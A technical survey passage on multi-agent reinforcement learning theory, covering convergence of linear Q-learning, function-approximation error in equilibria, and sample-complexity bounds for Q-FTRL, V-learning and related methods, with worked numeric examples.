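One way to restore convergence is to restrict the features in relation to the behaviour policy. Gao and colleagues use a condition from an earlier single-learner analysis. For some ξ > 0 and all weights θ,

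γ² · E[ max over a of (φ(s, a)·θ)² ] ≤ E[ (φ(s, a)·θ)² ] − ξ‖θ‖²,

where E averages over the stationary distribution. (Their paper prints the last term with the opposite sign. Any features would satisfy that version for a large enough ξ, including the diverging example, where the left side is 2.025 and the first term on the right is 1.25.)

To see why the condition works, let δ be the difference between the current weights and the solution. The maxima of two tables differ by at most the largest difference between their entries, and the next state has the same stationary distribution as the current one. Together with the inequality 2xy ≤ x² + y², this shows that an expected update with a small learning rate changes ‖δ‖² by at most about

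η · ( γ² · E[ max over a of (φ(s, a)·δ)² ] − E[ (φ(s, a)·δ)² ] ) ≤ −ηξ‖δ‖².

The condition is much stricter than necessary. A full table with two equally likely actions satisfies it only for γ² < 1/2, although tabular Q-learning converges for every γ below 1. Researchers have also changed the algorithm or proved something weaker than convergence. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) cites work on regularised Q-learning and a proof that linear Q-learning converges to a bounded set. Such a proof must restrict the behaviour policy, since the example above diverges.

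The other common assumption is completeness, which means that T maps every table in the family to another table in the family. The projection then changes nothing, and T again contracts by γ. Without completeness, Q-learning can diverge even if the family contains the true Q-function, as in the diverging example. Completeness holds in linear Markov games, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) points out that all players' Q-functions are linear in these games, and that tabular games are a special case.

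Much recent theory on large games assumes this linear structure. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends Nash Q-learning so that its regret grows with the number of features instead of the number of states. For games with uncertain transition probabilities, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) gives each player separate features to avoid exponential dependence on the number of players. Such results assume that the function-approximation error is zero.

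### An error that more data cannot remove

Suppose a seller chooses a low, medium or high price against a rival whose policy is fixed. There is one state, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the three prices earn 0, 1 and 0.5 per step on average. The true Q-values are therefore 9, 10 and 9.5. But the seller assumes that the Q-function is linear in the price, with features 1 and x, where x is −1, 0 or 1 for the low, medium and high price.

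If the seller tries all prices equally often, the best line through the average rewards is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. It misses the medium price by 0.5. Let m be the fitted Q-value of the medium price. The highest fitted value is m + 0.25, so the projected equation gives

m = 0.5 + 0.9 · (m + 0.25), hence m = 7.25.

The fitted values are 7, 7.25 and 7.5, so the error at the medium price is 2.75 even with unlimited data. The table shows the root-mean-square error at that price if individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the seller solves the equation with the sampled averages.

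| Samples | Full table | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 2.88 |
| 3,000 | 0.32 | 2.76 |
| 30,000 | 0.10 | 2.75 |

An error of 0.5 in each update has grown to 2.75 because the seller uses its own fitted values in the next targets. In general, if every new table is within e of the exact Bellman update, the discounted errors add up to at most e/(1 − γ), and errors that always point in the same direction reach this bound. Choosing actions from the resulting table can multiply the error by 2/(1 − γ), so the policy can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, that is 20,000 times the error of a single update. The seller's Q-value error is therefore at most 5, and its policy's loss at most 100. The policy actually loses 5, because the seller always charges the high price and earns 0.5 per step instead of 1.

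### Equilibria according to the features

Gao and colleagues combine linear Q-learning with the phases of fixed policies described earlier. The players should converge to a linear approximated equilibrium. For given baseline policies of the opponents, player i's fitted Q-function is the weighted sum of its features that is closest to its true optimal Q-function, counting errors at all state-action pairs equally. A policy is a best reply if, in every state, it picks an action that this fitted function rates highest. A deterministic joint policy is a linear approximated equilibrium if every player's policy is a best reply to the others.

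A policy can be a linear approximated equilibrium without being a Nash equilibrium, and the reverse is also possible. In the seller's case, the closest linear fit gives the low, medium and high prices values of 9.25, 9.5 and 9.75. The high price is therefore a best reply under the approximation, even though the seller would actually gain 5 by switching to the medium price.

Their theorem assumes that a linear approximated equilibrium exists and that strict best replies, in the new sense, lead to one from every joint policy. The features must be linearly independent, satisfy the convergence condition, and allow a near-solution of the Bellman equation. Specifically, the theorem requires b < (1 − γ)ζ/8, where b is a bound on the smallest Bellman error that the features allow, whatever the opponents' policies, and ζ is now the smallest nonzero gap between fitted action values.

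As in the tabular case, all errors together must stay below ζ/8. Function approximation uses up 2b/(1 − γ) of this allowance, which leaves

ζ/16 − b/(1 − γ)

each for the estimation error ε and the exploration error. This is positive only if b < (1 − γ)ζ/16, half the stated limit. As b approaches that value, ε and the exploration rate go to zero and the required phase length goes to infinity. The seller is far outside the permitted range. With ζ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9 the limit is 0.0016, while b is at least 0.61.

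For n players, and with L the longest shortest route to an equilibrium, the required phase length for rewards between 0 and 1 is of order

n · L · (D + 1)² · t_mix / ( ξ² · δ̃ · ε² ),

up to logarithms. Here D is the diameter of the set of permitted weights, and δ̃ is again the permitted probability that some player learns inaccurate values during L phases. The tabular bound contains only the logarithm of 1/δ̃. The linear version contains 1/δ̃ itself, because the proof bounds the mean-square error and then applies Markov's inequality. In the earlier example with four players and δ = 0.1, δ̃ is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², so this step costs a factor of 7 × 10¹¹ where the logarithm would be 27.

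The mixing time now multiplies 1/ε², and the proof technique is not the only reason. When the Q-function is stored in a table, the noise in each update has mean zero given the past. With too few features, errors at individual state-action pairs remain even at the solution and cancel only when averaged over the stationary distribution, so the learner needs a representative sample of states.

For example, suppose the two-state chain that switches with probability p has reward 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the only feature is a constant. For γ = 0.9 the solution is θ = 5, which is ten times the long-run share of time in the first state. Estimating θ to a standard error of 0.1 would take 2,500 independent draws, but it takes about 500,000 steps of the chain at p = 0.005.

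Slow mixing also makes the constant feature a worse fit. At p = 0.5 the true values are 5.5 and 4.5, so the function-approximation error is 0.5. The error rises to 2.6 at p = 0.05 and to 4.6 at p = 0.005, because the starting state then matters for much longer.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the closest fit to the true Q-function, which defines the equilibrium, as the same as the solution of the projected equation, which the learning rule converges to. Suppose the seller's high price earns 0.2 instead of 0.5. The closest line still rises with the price, so always charging the high price is a linear approximated equilibrium. But a seller who does so and rarely explores gives the other prices very little weight, so its line must pass almost exactly through the payoff of the high price. That line slopes downwards, so the seller switches to the low price, where the new line slopes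 upwards and the seller switches back.

This example violates the limit on b. A stricter limit could probably repair the proof, since a small b brings the two solutions close together. If the features can represent every relevant Q-function exactly, the solutions coincide. Gao and colleagues show that in that case play reaches a Nash equilibrium.

The experiment ran the algorithm on the same three-by-three grid as before. It used 18 polynomial features to describe each player's 21 state-action pairs, so the reduction in size is small. With at least 100 phases of 1,000 steps each, all 50 runs visited a linear approximated equilibrium at least once. The share of phases at such an equilibrium grew with the number and length of the phases. The experiment did not measure how often play was at a Nash equilibrium.

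The convergence condition fails in this experiment for every baseline policy. The grid has nine states and therefore nine baseline pairs, so some nonzero combination of the eighteen independent features is zero on all nine. The remaining actions have a combined probability of at most 0.27 in any state, well below γ² = 0.5625. The results therefore provide little evidence about the theorem, although they suggest that the algorithm can work without its assumptions.

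### Separate weights for values and policies

A zero-sum game needs a different method, because its equilibrium may require players to randomise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, adapt the two-loop algorithm for opponents who both keep learning. A table of policies would be as large as a table of values, so each player i stores two sets of weights, w for its value estimates and θ for its policy. At every step of the inner loop it updates

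new θ = (1 − β) · θ + β · w,

new w = w + α · φ(s, aᵢ) · [ r + γ · v(s′) − φ(s, aᵢ)·w ],

and draws its action from a softmax over the values φ(s, aᵢ)·θ. If w becomes longer than a radius M, the player shortens it to M. The state values v stay frozen for K steps. Afterwards the player recomputes v from w and θ, with action values clipped to the range ±1/(1 − γ).

Freezing v turns the inner loop into an ordinary regression whose targets do not depend on w. As in the tabular version, β is much smaller than α. With β = 1, the two sets of weights would be the same, and the method would resemble the deep Q-network, which uses a neural network for the values.

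Freezing the targets and clipping do not fix the problem with the projection. In the diverging example with equally frequent actions, each round of frozen targets would still multiply θ by 1.08. Clipping at 10 would stop the growth at θ = 5.4, but the learner would then estimate the value of state 2 as 10 when its true value is 0. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a version of completeness for all pairs of softmax policies, so the function-approximation error is zero in their theorem.

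They also assume that the chain mixes at some minimum rate under all these policies, and that every combination of features with weights of length 1 has a mean square of at least λ > 0. Let A be the larger number of actions and z the uniform mixing time to precision β. For constant learning rates, the theorem bounds the expected Nash gap of the final policies, up to a constant, by the sum of

A²Tγ^(T − 1) / ( τ²(1 − γ)⁴ )

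A³K · (1 − β/2)^((K − z − 1)/2) / ( τ³λ(1 − γ)⁷ )

A²z√α / ( τ^(5/2) · λ^(5/4) · (1 − γ)^(13/2) )

A³β / ( α · τ³λ²(1 − γ)⁷ )

τ · log A / (1 − γ)²

and two smaller terms proportional to z²α and (β/α)². More rounds T and longer inner loops K remove only the first two. The next two are the noise and the lag of w behind the opponent, and they shrink only with α and β/α. The last is the smoothing bias, which requires a lower temperature.

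Chen and colleagues state that the sample complexity is polynomial but do not give the exponents, which follow from the terms of the bound. The temperature must be of order ε, α of order ε⁷/z², and β/α of order ε⁴. The inner loop takes about 1/β steps, so the total is Õ(z²/ε¹¹) for fixed λ. With the discount factor included, the bound also grows with the 37th power of the effective horizon. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the horizon and ε factors alone give 10⁴⁸ steps. Chen and colleagues believe the rate is not tight.

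λ also probably does not stay fixed. For a table, λ is the probability of the rarest state-action pair, which softmax can bring arbitrarily close to zero as the weights grow. The radius M limits the weights, but the theorem requires M to be at least 1/(√λ(1 − γ)). A smaller λ therefore requires a larger radius, which permits more extreme policies and an even smaller λ. For tables with at least two actions, no radius is large enough for the λ it allows. Table entries stay within ±1/(1 − γ) even without the projection, which would repair the argument for tables, but λ would still shrink exponentially in 1/τ.

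The main difficulty in the proof is that moving θ along a straight line moves the softmax policy along a curve. Take one state, and let X₁ and X₂ be the two players' payoff matrices. If w were always exact, player 1's action values q₁ would follow

new q₁ = (1 − β) · q₁ + β · X₁ · softmax(q₂/τ).

Substituting q₁ = X₁u₂ and q₂ = X₂u₁ turns this into the familiar rule in which each u moves towards a softened best response. The Nash gap with entropy bonuses shrinks under that rule, but u need not be a probability distribution, so its entropy may be undefined. Chen and colleagues therefore compare u with nearby distributions and add a penalty for the distance. They measure this distance after multiplying by the payoff matrix, so the formula contains only the q's and works even when the matrix has no inverse. The resulting quantity shrinks by a factor of 1 − β/2 per step, apart from an error of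 order β².

### Batch learning with networked agents

*Finite-Sample Analysis For Decentralized Batch Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) keeps the function-approximation error in its bound, separate from the sampling error. N agents share a goal and record a single trajectory of T steps under a fixed joint behaviour policy. All agents see the states and joint actions, but each sees only its own rewards.

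The agents then run K rounds of fitted Q-iteration on this data. In each round, every agent uses its current Q-function to compute targets for all recorded transitions. The team looks for the function in a chosen family H that minimises the squared error averaged over agents and transitions, with each agent exchanging weights only with its neighbours in the network. A second version, for two such teams in a zero-sum game, replaces the maximum in the targets with the value of a matrix game.

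The loss of the final policy, as a root-mean-square difference in Q-values, is at most

C · E(H) + C · (sampling error) + (communication error) + 4√2 · Q_max · γ^(K/2)/(1 − γ)²,

where Q_max is the largest possible Q-value and C = 4γ√κ/(√2(1 − γ)²). E(H) takes the function in H whose Bellman update is hardest to approximate and measures the distance from that update to H. It is zero if H is complete. The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) in C again come from accumulating errors over rounds and from choosing actions with the resulting Q-function.

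The number κ measures how well the data cover the situations that other policies would reach. A state with 1 per cent of the data can have a squared error 100 times the average, and a policy that spends all its time there incurs the full error. The theorem requires κ to be finite.

The sampling error falls as T^(−1/4) because the squared error of each fit exceeds the best possible one by at most about 1/√T, and the sampling error scales with the square root of that excess. Including all factors of the horizon, the required number of transitions grows as 1/((1 − γ)¹²ε⁴), which is 10¹⁶ for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It grows only polynomially with the logarithm of the number of joint actions. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and the natural logarithm of that number is 11.5.

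Zhang and colleagues allow successive samples to depend on each other, but assume that the recorded process is stationary and exponentially β-mixing. The dependence between the past and the future after a gap of m steps then falls at least as fast as exp(−b·m^ζ), up to a constant, where b and ζ describe the mixing rate. A finite chain with mixing time t_mix satisfies this with ζ = 1 and b ≈ 0.7/t_mix. When mixing is slow, T appears in the sampling term only as T/t_mix, so the mixing time multiplies 1/ε⁴ in the sample complexity. The agents do not need to know b or ζ.

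With linear features, enough data, rounds and communication bring the bound arbitrarily close to C · E(H), but not below it. For the seller who fits a straight line, E(H) is 0.35 and C is at least 255, so the bound levels off at 90 or more. The policy's actual loss by this measure is 4.5. No Q-value in that problem exceeds 10.

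## Learning from a simulator or from restarted episodes

A player who learns from one long trajectory has to wait for the game to return to a state, and the mixing time and minimum occupancy describe how long that takes. Neither quantity appears in the bounds for learning from a simulator or from restarted episodes. A simulator, or generative model, returns a random next state for any state and joint action the learner chooses. In the push-or-wait game, where mixing could take 887,000 steps, the learner could sample the outcome of both players pushing as often as it liked. With restarted episodes, the players cannot choose their samples, but the game returns to its starting state every H steps. The chain doesn't need to approach a stationary distribution, because the starting state and the policies determine how likely each state is at each step.

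Most of these results concern finite-horizon games. Each game lasts H steps, with undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1 and transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. Values are therefore at most H, and every step needs its own table.

The running example has ten players with five actions each, S = 10 states, H = 10 and ε = 0.1. The players have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, but their action counts A₁, …, A₁₀ sum to only 50.

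### Estimating the whole game

The most direct method draws n transitions for every step, state and joint action, estimates the transition probabilities from their frequencies, and solves the estimated game. If the value of the next state has variance v_h at step h, the estimation errors add up to about √(v₁/n) + … + √(v_H/n). The variances total at most about H², since the whole reward lies between 0 and H. The sum is largest when they are equal, which gives an error of at most √(H³/n). An accuracy of ε thus requires n to be of order H³/ε². The game has S · H · ∏Aᵢ table entries, where ∏Aᵢ is the number of joint actions, so the total is

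S · H⁴ · ∏Aᵢ / ε²

up to logarithms. Chen, Chi and colleagues give this bound for ε ≤ √H. In the example it comes to about 10¹⁴ samples, and even one sample per entry would take almost a billion.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game may be infeasible. The problem is PPAD-hard in general-sum games, where the players' interests need not be opposed, so it probably has no efficient algorithm. Researchers therefore often settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action and tells each player its part, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and play independently. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws the players' actions independently.

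Under the weaker condition, players can be told to choose an action that is always worse than another. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. If both choose A or both choose B, each gets 1. If one chooses A and the other B, or both choose C, each gets 0. If only one chooses C, that player gets −1 and the other gets 0.5. Choosing C is therefore always worse than choosing A. Now suppose a mediator picks A, B or C with equal probability and tells both players to choose it. Obeying gives each player 2/3 on average, while always playing A gives only 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, a player who has just been told C would gain 0.5 by switching to A. A correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than the coarse version but less strict than Nash, also rules out gains from disobeying after hearing the recommendation.

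As in Etesami's games, players can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium by learning separately. Suppose that no player in a repeated matrix game could have earned more than e extra per round on average by always playing one fixed action. If a mediator then picks past rounds at random and has the players repeat their actions from those rounds, no player can expect to gain more than e per round by opting out.

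In a two-player zero-sum game, the same record also gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average policies and v player 1's average payoff. Player 1 can get at most v + e against ȳ, and x̄ guarantees player 1 at least v − e. Subtracting these bounds cancels v, so the Nash gap of x̄ and ȳ is at most 2e. The cancellation requires that one player's gain be the other's loss.

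With more than two players, or when the players' interests are not directly opposed, the averages need not be close to a Nash equilibrium. Wang (2026) notes in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game can grow exponentially with the number of players. The bounds below that do not contain the product of the players' action counts apply only to coarse correlated equilibria or to Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games.

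### Sampling against the opponents' current policies

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022) replaces the product of the players' action counts in the sample complexity with their sum. Its algorithm, Q-FTRL, combines Q-learning with follow-the-regularized-leader, a method for choosing actions when payoffs may change arbitrarily from round to round.

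Q-FTRL works backwards from the last step and spends K rounds on each. In every round, player i goes through all states s and all its own actions aᵢ. For each pair, the algorithm draws the other players' actions from their current policies and requests one transition for the resulting joint action. With reward r and next state s′, the player updates

new Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (1 − α) · old Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α · ( r + Vᵢ(s′) ),

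where Vᵢ is the finished value estimate for the following step. Its new policy plays each action with probability proportional to exp(η · Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)). Over the rounds, α falls roughly as 1/k and η grows roughly as √(k/H), where k is the number of the round.

In the example, the other nine players have almost two million combinations of actions. A player's decision depends only on what each of its own five actions earns on average against the policies in use, so it does not need a payoff for every combination. The error in that average depends on the number of draws and the spread of the payoffs, not on the number of combinations, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country.

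This works only if the sampling is adaptive. If the algorithm always drew the opponents' actions uniformly, a player would learn to respond to opponents who act at random. Drawing the actions from the opponents' current policies keeps the averages relevant as those policies change.

When two opponents learned from a single trajectory, a softmax policy with a low temperature left unlikely actions with almost no data. Here 1/η acts as the temperature and also falls, but the simulator supplies a sample for each of a player's own actions in every round, however unlikely the action is under the policy.

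Each value estimate Vᵢ is a weighted average of past targets plus a bonus, which compensates for what the player could still gain by changing its policy and for sampling error. The bonus at one step is about (variance + H)/√(KH). Since the variances over all steps total about H², the bonuses add up to about √(H³/K), and K must be of order H³/ε². If the proof instead used the largest possible variance, H², at every step, K would have to be of order H⁵/ε². With one sample per player, state and own action in each round, the total is

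S · H⁴ · (A₁ + … + A_m) / ε²

for m players, up to logarithms. This holds for every ε up to H, without a burn-in. In the example it gives 5 × 10⁸ samples instead of 10¹⁴.

With ten players, the hidden logarithms remove most of this advantage. The Q-FTRL bound contains the fourth power of a logarithm that is about 37 here, while the plug-in bound contains a single logarithm of about 41. With δ = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, Q-FTRL requires 9 × 10¹⁴ samples and the plug-in method requires 4 × 10¹⁵, only about four times as many. But adding an eleventh player with five actions would multiply the plug-in requirement by five and raise the Q-FTRL requirement by only about a tenth.

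### The gap between the sum and the largest action count

No algorithm can guarantee success in every game with fewer than about

S · H⁴ · max Aᵢ / ε²

samples. This is the single-agent lower bound, which carries over to games in which only one player has a choice. Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, use this reduction for two players who learn from episodes. The bound covers coarse correlated equilibria as well as Nash equilibria, because with one active player both only require a near-optimal policy.

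For a fixed number of players, Q-FTRL is therefore optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. In the example, the sum is ten times the largest action count, and this ratio grows with the number of players. In their November 2026 monograph, Chen, Chi and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can close this gap, but conjecture that the lower bound is the true limit.

A result by Wang from the same month supports the conjecture. Wang mainly studies games in which the simulator's transition probabilities may be slightly wrong, but a remark in the paper covers accurate simulators. In each round, the players draw one joint action from their current policies and request one transition, and they all learn from that sample, whereas Q-FTRL draws separate samples for each player. Sharing the samples removes the sum, but each player sees the payoff of only one of its actions per round.

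The errors of H steps add up, so each step must be accurate to about ε/H. With payoffs up to H and A actions, learning from one payoff at a time takes about A · H²/(ε/H)² rounds. Multiplying by the S · H combinations of state and step gives

S · H⁵ · max Aᵢ / ε².

Wang's bound depends on the largest action count, as the lower bound does, but has one more factor of H. It is smaller than the Q-FTRL bound when the sum of the action counts exceeds H times the largest. The two are equal in the example, which has ten players and ten steps. Wang also gives all constants, at least when the rewards are known. With these constants and δ = 0.01, the bound for the example is 3 × 10¹² samples, fewer than in either of the calculations above that set unknown constants to 1.

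### Exploration bonuses in place of mixing

When the players learn from episodes, they can reach a state only by taking actions that lead to it. Optimistic algorithms start every value estimate at its maximum and add a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. If an action has a high estimate, then either it is good or the players try it until its estimate falls.

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, apply this idea to two-player zero-sum games. Their optimistic Nash Q-learning keeps an upper estimate Q⁺ and a lower estimate Q⁻ for every step, state and joint action. On the t-th visit to an entry, the upper table changes by

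new Q⁺(s, a, b) = (1 − α) · old Q⁺(s, a, b) + α · ( r + V⁺(s′) + β ),

with α = (H + 1)/(H + t) and β of order √(H³/t). The lower table uses V⁻ and subtracts β. In each state, the players follow a coarse correlated equilibrium of the matrix game in which player 1 receives Q⁺ and player 2 pays Q⁻. The two tables differ, so this game is not zero-sum, but a linear program still finds a coarse correlated equilibrium.

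The number of episodes follows from adding up the bonuses. At a given step, an entry with n visits uses bonuses that total about √(H³n). Let A and B be the players' action counts. All S · A · B entries at that step share K visits, one per episode, so their bonuses total at most √(H³ · S · A · B · K), which happens when the visits are equal. Over H steps, the average difference between the upper and lower value of the starting state is then about

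√( H⁵ · S · A · B / K ).

This falls to ε after H⁵ · S · A · B/ε² episodes.

Rarely visited entries add little to the sum, so the bound does not depend on the minimum occupancy. The guarantee is also weaker than one for the whole Q-function because it covers only the value from the starting state. Estimates for states that play seldom reaches may still be far off.

An accurate value alone does not give the players good policies, so Bai and colleagues extract them from the record of play. At each step, a player randomly picks an earlier visit to the current state and joint action, favoring recent visits, and continues with the policy from that episode. The resulting policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, but they depend on the history, and the players must store their policies from all K episodes.

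### Learning values without a joint-action table

Bai and colleagues' second algorithm, Nash V-learning, stores a value for each state and step. In the ten-player example, a player would keep 100 values instead of 977 million Q-values. The player updates them as Q-learning does, with the target r + V(s′) + β, and also keeps a policy over its own actions.

A separate bandit algorithm at each state and step chooses the policy. It receives only the loss of the action played, so it divides that loss by the probability of playing the action, which makes its loss estimates correct on average. For example, if a player picks an action with probability 1/5 and loses 6, the algorithm records a loss of 30 for that action and 0 for the others.

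After t visits to a state, a player with A actions has an average regret of about H · √(A/t) against the best fixed action, up to logarithms and an extra factor that depends on H. The opponents influence the payoffs, but the bound holds for any sequence of payoffs, so it does not depend on their action counts. The sum of bonuses now has S entries per step instead of S · A · B, and each bonus contains √A, so the product of action counts does not appear in the sum.

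Bai and colleagues obtained a bound of H⁶ · S · (A + B)/ε² episodes for Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, reduced it to

H⁵ · S · max Aᵢ / ε²

episodes and extended it to coarse correlated equilibria with any number of players. A correlated equilibrium costs another factor of max Aᵢ, because the bandit algorithm must also rule out gains from replacing one particular action with another.

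The players do not communicate while learning. To carry out a coarse correlated equilibrium afterwards, they need a shared random seed so that they all replay policies from the same earlier episodes. In zero-sum games they do not need the seed, and a variant of V-learning gives policies that depend only on the current state and step.

V-learning uses a separate bandit algorithm at each state because a player cannot efficiently keep its regret low over complete policies against arbitrary opponents. Bai and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method for doing so would also solve learning parity with noise, a problem researchers believe is hard and use in cryptography. Their construction has only two states and two actions per player.

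Observing more than its own payoff can help a player learn, but so far this has not improved the worst-case order of the number of episodes needed. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (Mu, Chen and Jia, 2026) studies games where a player's reward depends on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total electricity demand. A player who observes the aggregate can calculate what each of its own actions would have earned immediately, but still does not know which state each would have led to. With ten steps left, the immediate reward makes up at most 1 of a possible total of 10, so most of the uncertainty remains. Mu and colleagues prove tighter bounds for individual stages of learning, but their overall bound for a coarse correlated equilibrium is again of order H⁵ · S · max Aᵢ/ε² episodes. If the player could also predict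 future values accurately enough, the factor √A would disappear from the bound for a single stage.

The table converts episodes to transitions by multiplying by H.

| Method | Data | Equilibrium | Transitions, without constants and logarithms | Ten-player example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | simulator | Nash or coarse correlated | S · H⁴ · ∏Aᵢ / ε² | 10¹⁴ |
| Q-FTRL | simulator | Nash for two-player zero-sum, otherwise coarse correlated | S · H⁴ · ΣAᵢ / ε² | 5 × 10⁸ |
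| Shared samples (Wang) | simulator | coarse correlated | S · H⁵ · max Aᵢ / ε² | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Nash Q-learning | episodes | Nash, two-player zero-sum | S · H⁶ · A₁A₂ / ε² | two players only |
| V-learning | episodes | Nash for two-player zero-sum, otherwise coarse correlated | S · H⁶ · max Aᵢ / ε² | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Lower bound | either | Nash or coarse correlated | S · H⁴ · max Aᵢ / ε² | 5 × 10⁷ |

### Why H is not the effective horizon

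The exponents of H in these bounds are not directly comparable with the exponents of 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted ones. For discounted zero-sum games with a simulator, *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games…* (2020) bounds the number of samples per state and joint action by about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). The total over all states and joint actions therefore grows with the third power of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), while the finite-horizon plug-in bound grows with the fourth power of H. This doesn't mean that discounted games are easier to sample. The extra factor of H arises because a finite-horizon game may have different transition probabilities at each of its H steps, while a discounted game has only one set.

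The exponent on 1/(1 − γ) also depends on what the learner must compute. In the same 2020 analysis, 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples per entry are enough to estimate the value of the game to within ε. If the players then compute their policies by solving matrix games with the learned Q-function, the bound for an ε-accurate Nash equilibrium rises to 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²). The exponent returns to 3 if the solution method responds smoothly to small changes in the estimated game.

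Cutting off a discounted game after H steps does not make H equal to the effective horizon either. For γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, but the rewards after step H are worth up to 10 · 0.9^H, which first drops below 0.1 at H = 44. A factor of H⁴ is about 375 times larger at H = 44 than at H = 10.

The policies also differ, because a finite-horizon policy may change from step to step, while the discounted bounds in the earlier sections mostly concern policies that stay the same over time. This restriction makes the problem much harder in general-sum games. Mu and colleagues point out that even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard to compute if the policy may depend only on the current state.
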